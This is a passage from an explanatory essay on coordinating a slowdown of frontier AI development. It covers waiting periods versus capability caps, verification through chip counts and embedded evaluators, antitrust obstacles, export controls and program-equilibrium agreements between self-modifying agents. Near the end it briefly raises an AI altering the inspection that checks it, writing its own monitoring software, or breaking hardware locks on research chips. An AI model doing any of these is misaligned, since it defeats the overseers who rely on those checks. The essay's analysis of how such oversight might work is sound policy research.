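Slower progress also delays AI's benefits, which according to Amodei include better medicine, scientific discoveries and less poverty. At the 3% annual discount rate in Gan's model, a 126-day delay reduces AI's future value by about 1%. If the risk of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 25%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. Four months matter much more to someone with a fatal disease. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the risk would have to fall by about 4.9 points.

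The designs also affect customers differently. Under Amodei's waiting period, customers can use a new model immediately and lose only the progress it would have brought to later models. Under a capability cap, they can't use a model above the limit until the limit rises. Patel's condition could even give customers new models sooner than they would otherwise get them.

A cap can also cause a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose the parties freeze the size of training runs for two years while companies continue to buy chips and improve their software. If available compute doubles every six months, the first run after the freeze can use 16 times as much compute as the last run before it. If software also becomes three times as efficient each year, the new run is equivalent to one 144 times as large as the old one. A company could then skip several generations that researchers could otherwise have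 studied, which would defeat much of the purpose of pacing. Stein-Perlman points to a similar danger if China stole the algorithms companies had developed under a cap, since the United States would probably stop pacing at once.

The parties could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap in small steps instead of lifting it all at once. They could also limit research compute during the freeze, so that fewer improvements pile up. A waiting period creates a much smaller backlog, because each new model starts contributing to research when its wait ends.

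## How can such a limit be checked and enforced?

Rivals will keep to a limit only if each would quickly learn that another had broken it. In the repeated version of the speed example, restraint failed once a breach could stay secret for seven periods. How quickly rivals would notice a breach depends on what the limit covers.

### What an outsider can see

Chips and electricity are the easiest things to check. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales records show roughly who owns how many. A group of 100,000 chips, at about a kilowatt each, needs at least 100 megawatts, and a building that uses as much electricity as a small city is hard to hide. Anyone can also test a model once a company has released it.

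Chip counts and power use don't show what the chips are doing. Suppose a rule limits capability research to 10% of each company's compute. A company that secretly used 30% would own the same chips and draw about the same power as if it had complied, and it could claim that the extra 20% was serving customers. Outsiders also can't see models that a company uses only internally, so they can't tell whether it is observing a waiting period. Ideas for better algorithms are even harder to track, because a researcher can remember an idea and take it elsewhere.

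An outsider can therefore check a limit on total compute reasonably well. The waiting period and the common research share need someone inside.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company host "embedded evaluators", outside experts with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff.

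Anthropic began the following month. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators had moved in and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate. The White House Accord's signatories commit to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but the commitment is voluntary. Amodei's proposed law would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which Lifland supports.

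METR had this kind of access for its November reports on Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from them, but METR had the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. It could also disagree publicly, as it did over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

Readers of these reports have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but rivals in an agreement might not need more detail. A rival only needs to know whether Anthropic has kept to the limit, which an evaluator can answer with a yes or a no. It doesn't need to know how Anthropic trains its models.

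The rival then has to trust the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

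For a speed limit, the evaluators' lack of authority is the most serious of these problems. A company that was about to break an agreement could first end its evaluators' access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. That would at least warn its rivals, who could treat it as a breach. A law could give evaluators a right to stay, and the parties could let a government or the other companies choose and pay them. Until other companies admit evaluators on similar terms, Anthropic's arrangement shows only that Anthropic is willing to be monitored.

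### What would work today

States would find it harder to trust each other's evaluators, so researchers have looked for methods that rely less on goodwill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One is security features built into the chips, two are monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

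Several imperfect layers of verification can together catch most breaches. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a breach, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 5% of the time. In practice the failures would probably be related, because a government that can tamper with the devices can also intimidate the whistleblowers.

Some of the technology for these layers still has to be built, and some has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. In principle, a company could publish a cryptographic proof that it had run only permitted computations, without revealing its data or its model. But by a rough estimate in the same work, producing the proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the original calculation, so a calculation that takes one second would take almost six days to prove. Existing methods also fail to hide the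 model's architecture, which companies regard as highly sensitive.

A cheaper method is to rerun a sample of the work. Suppose a company declares what each block of computing was for, and an inspector reruns a random 1% of the blocks in a secure facility. If the company has misdescribed 100 blocks, the inspector has a 63% chance of rerunning at least one of them, and if it has misdescribed 300, the chance is 95%. Large violations are much easier to catch than small ones, so this method suits a limit on large-scale research.

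But sampling can check only the computing that a company declares. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, distinguishes between a correct declaration and a complete one. For AI, a complete declaration means that no one is running a secret data centre, and inspectors would have to establish this from chip sales, power use and intelligence reports.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more hopeful assessment of the near term. Many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but physical access can often replace them. For example, inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and check the cables directly, without cryptographic proof. On this view, how soon an agreement could start depends more on how much access governments will grant than on new inventions.

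The same work uses limits on pretraining compute as its example, because the field doesn't understand AI safety well enough to base a treaty on proof that a model is safe. This is a sensible choice for a study of verification, since a limit on training compute is among the easiest to verify, but such a limit weakens every year as software improves.

### When slowing down together is illegal

Even companies that trusted each other's evaluators might hesitate to sign, because American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds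 as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend them by explaining why they were a good idea. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a court could easily see a joint pause as one.

The companies' legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a formal pact, the risk is high. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

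The law therefore hinders enforcement in particular, because the firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties that make a pause believable are also good evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement.

Companies also can't count on a court to accept safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

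The first such lawsuit was filed within a week of Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation.

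The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI employees, including its line about competitive pressure. Schulman hoped the letter would create common knowledge, which helps players in a stag hunt trust each other. But in an antitrust case, the same statements may help prove a conspiracy. The plaintiffs still have to show that several executives agreeing with an essay amounts to an agreement between their companies.

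### What the government could do

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one before starting work on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is plausible for shared tests or incident reports, but less reassuring for a binding speed limit, which restricts output directly.

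Officials in Washington have so far been unsympathetic to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said as a personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, since the regulations could keep new competitors out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In October, the companies were asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics on the left, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

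The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts in November, and the most common answer was that companies need guidance but not an exemption. Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that the agencies should weigh lost competition against safety at all, given the engineers' case.

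A letter or guideline would remove only part of the risk, because it states what federal officials intend to do but doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. He also thinks a statute is the least likely solution in the near term.

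A statute would also make more economic sense than a waiver because it would bind companies that refused to join an agreement, and legislators could consider customers and bystanders, whom a private agreement between rivals leaves out. Amodei's November plan asks for legislation that would apply to every leading developer.

### Can one country slow down alone?

An American statute would not bind Chinese developers. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that people can make the risks of AI "very small" if they make the right choices. Lifland points out that Amodei wrote little there about international coordination. He infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei never says so. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research, so the United States would probably need an agreement with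 China.

If a country slows down alone, the time it gains before its rival catches up equals its lead, however sharply it slows. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China gains half a month of progress on them every month and catches up after 18 months. By then the American companies have made nine months of progress instead of 18, so they have gained nine months for safety work. If they stop completely, China catches up after nine months, and they again gain nine months.

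The calculation changes if restrictions on chip exports hold Chinese companies to 70% of full American speed. With the Americans at half speed, China then needs 45 months to close the gap, and the Americans gain about 22 months. If the Americans slow only to 70%, China never catches up. This is why Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concedes that the United States might not need international cooperation in the short term if it had strong export controls and very good security for its model weights.

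In this example, a domestic slowdown could gain the year or two Amodei hopes for, but only if the controls work and nobody steals the models. To gain the many years Lifland wants, the controls would have to slow China much more, or Americans would have to be content to go only a little slower than they could. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence, which nobody knows.

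The two also disagree about the order of steps. Amodei sees coordination with authoritarian governments as a third step, after evaluators and domestic coordination, though he says the steps can overlap. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious.

In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help both sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't let either side count the other's chips.

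### Programs that read each other

AI agents might be able to make agreements that people can't, because one program can read another before it acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this idea in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. In his model, each player submits a program, which receives the other player's code as input and then chooses a move.

Suppose the two agents that can change themselves at a speed of 2 or 5 each submit a program with one instruction: if the other program's code is identical to mine, choose 2, and otherwise choose 5. The code matches, so both programs choose 2 and each agent gets 0. If one agent submits anything else, the other agent's program chooses 5, and the first agent can get at most −4.5. Neither agent gains by switching programs, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which both go slowly. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperation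 would require repeated play or an enforcer, but here the agents meet only once.

The arrangement is fragile because an extra space or a renamed variable makes the two programs different, and both agents then race even though they meant the same thing. Two companies that wrote cooperative programs separately would almost certainly fail to match. The program would also race against an agent that always went slowly, since that agent's code is different. It also doesn't help agents choose the slow outcome in the first place, because two programs that always choose 5 are in equilibrium too.

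In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a more robust program, whose choice depends on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will choose 2 against it. If it finds one, it chooses 2, and otherwise it chooses 5.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why two such programs don't get stuck, each waiting for proof that the other will go first. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs choose 2. If X has a proof, both programs will find it and choose 2, which makes X true. The system can verify this reasoning from the code alone, so by the theorem it can prove X. Both programs find the proof and go slowly, even if different companies wrote them in different styles.

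The program is also hard to exploit, because it goes slowly only if it has proved that its rival will. Real programs can't search forever for a proof, but Andrew Critch later proved a version of the theorem for programs that stop after a fixed amount of searching, provided they search long enough.

Nobody can do this with today's leading models. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and no one knows how to prove a claim like "this model will never exceed the limit". The method is more promising for a small, readable program that controls something the model needs. For example, two companies could each use such a program to cap the number of chips available for their research. Each would also need evidence that the program it had read was the one running, which security features built into chips could provide.

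### Signatories that change

A limit on self-modification lets its parties keep changing themselves, only more slowly. A party may therefore stop wanting the agreement, or it may alter the code that the inspectors approved. A country that signs an arms treaty may also change, for example by electing a new government, but the treaty doesn't usually regulate that kind of change.

The worked example shows how a change of values can undo an agreement. At first, both agents would like to move at 2, and they agree to do so because each would lose 4.5 points in a race. Suppose that after some years of permitted upgrades, both would like to move at 5. Judged by its new values, each agent now loses ½ × 3² = 4.5 points by staying at 2. Racing would take them to 8, where each would also lose 4.5 points, so the threat of a race no longer deters either of them. Both would be happy to raise the limit to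 5, and if their values kept shifting, they might later raise it again.

Changing an agent's code causes a problem even if its values stay the same, because an inspection covers only the version inspected. An agreement that relies on agents having identical code would fail at the first upgrade. A proof-based agreement could survive, but only if the upgrade leaves the part of the program that searches for proofs intact, so that the new version can find a new one.

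The obvious remedy is to inspect again after each change. If each inspection takes two months and a party may not use a new version until it passes, the party can adopt at most six versions a year. The inspections themselves therefore limit how fast it can change. They also give developers a reason to pay for faster inspections, which is good if the checks stay as thorough.

Outside review is currently slow compared with the changes. METR published its review of the risks from Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. The longer of Amodei's proposed waits, 90 days, would have ended by then. Evaluators who already work inside the company should be quicker, but they will have more to check as AI development speeds up.

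Inspectors should also compare each version with the one that made the agreement, not just the previous one, because small losses of values compound. The AI under inspection must not be able to alter the inspection. This is already a practical concern, since Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase and could end up writing the software that monitors it.

Another remedy is to keep the limit in force unless the parties vote to end it. Suppose three parties each have a 10% chance per year of ceasing to want the agreement, and never change back. If all three have to renew it every year, the agreement has a 21% chance of lasting five years. If it ends only when all three want to leave, the chance is 93%. The second rule gives more weight to what the parties wanted before they changed, much as Gandhi's friend does in the story of the pills.

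Default renewal has a drawback, because parties can also change their minds for good reasons. They may discover that the limit is stricter than necessary, or that it makes them less safe. The agreement could therefore let the parties loosen the limit if evaluators who have not been through the same changes confirm the reasons.

A voting rule can't bind a party that is willing to cheat. The parties could instead use research chips that stop working by default unless they receive a fresh permit every month. A party that wanted to leave would then have to get permits from someone else or break the lock. The chips would have to resist a determined owner, which might be an AI that was getting better at breaking locks.
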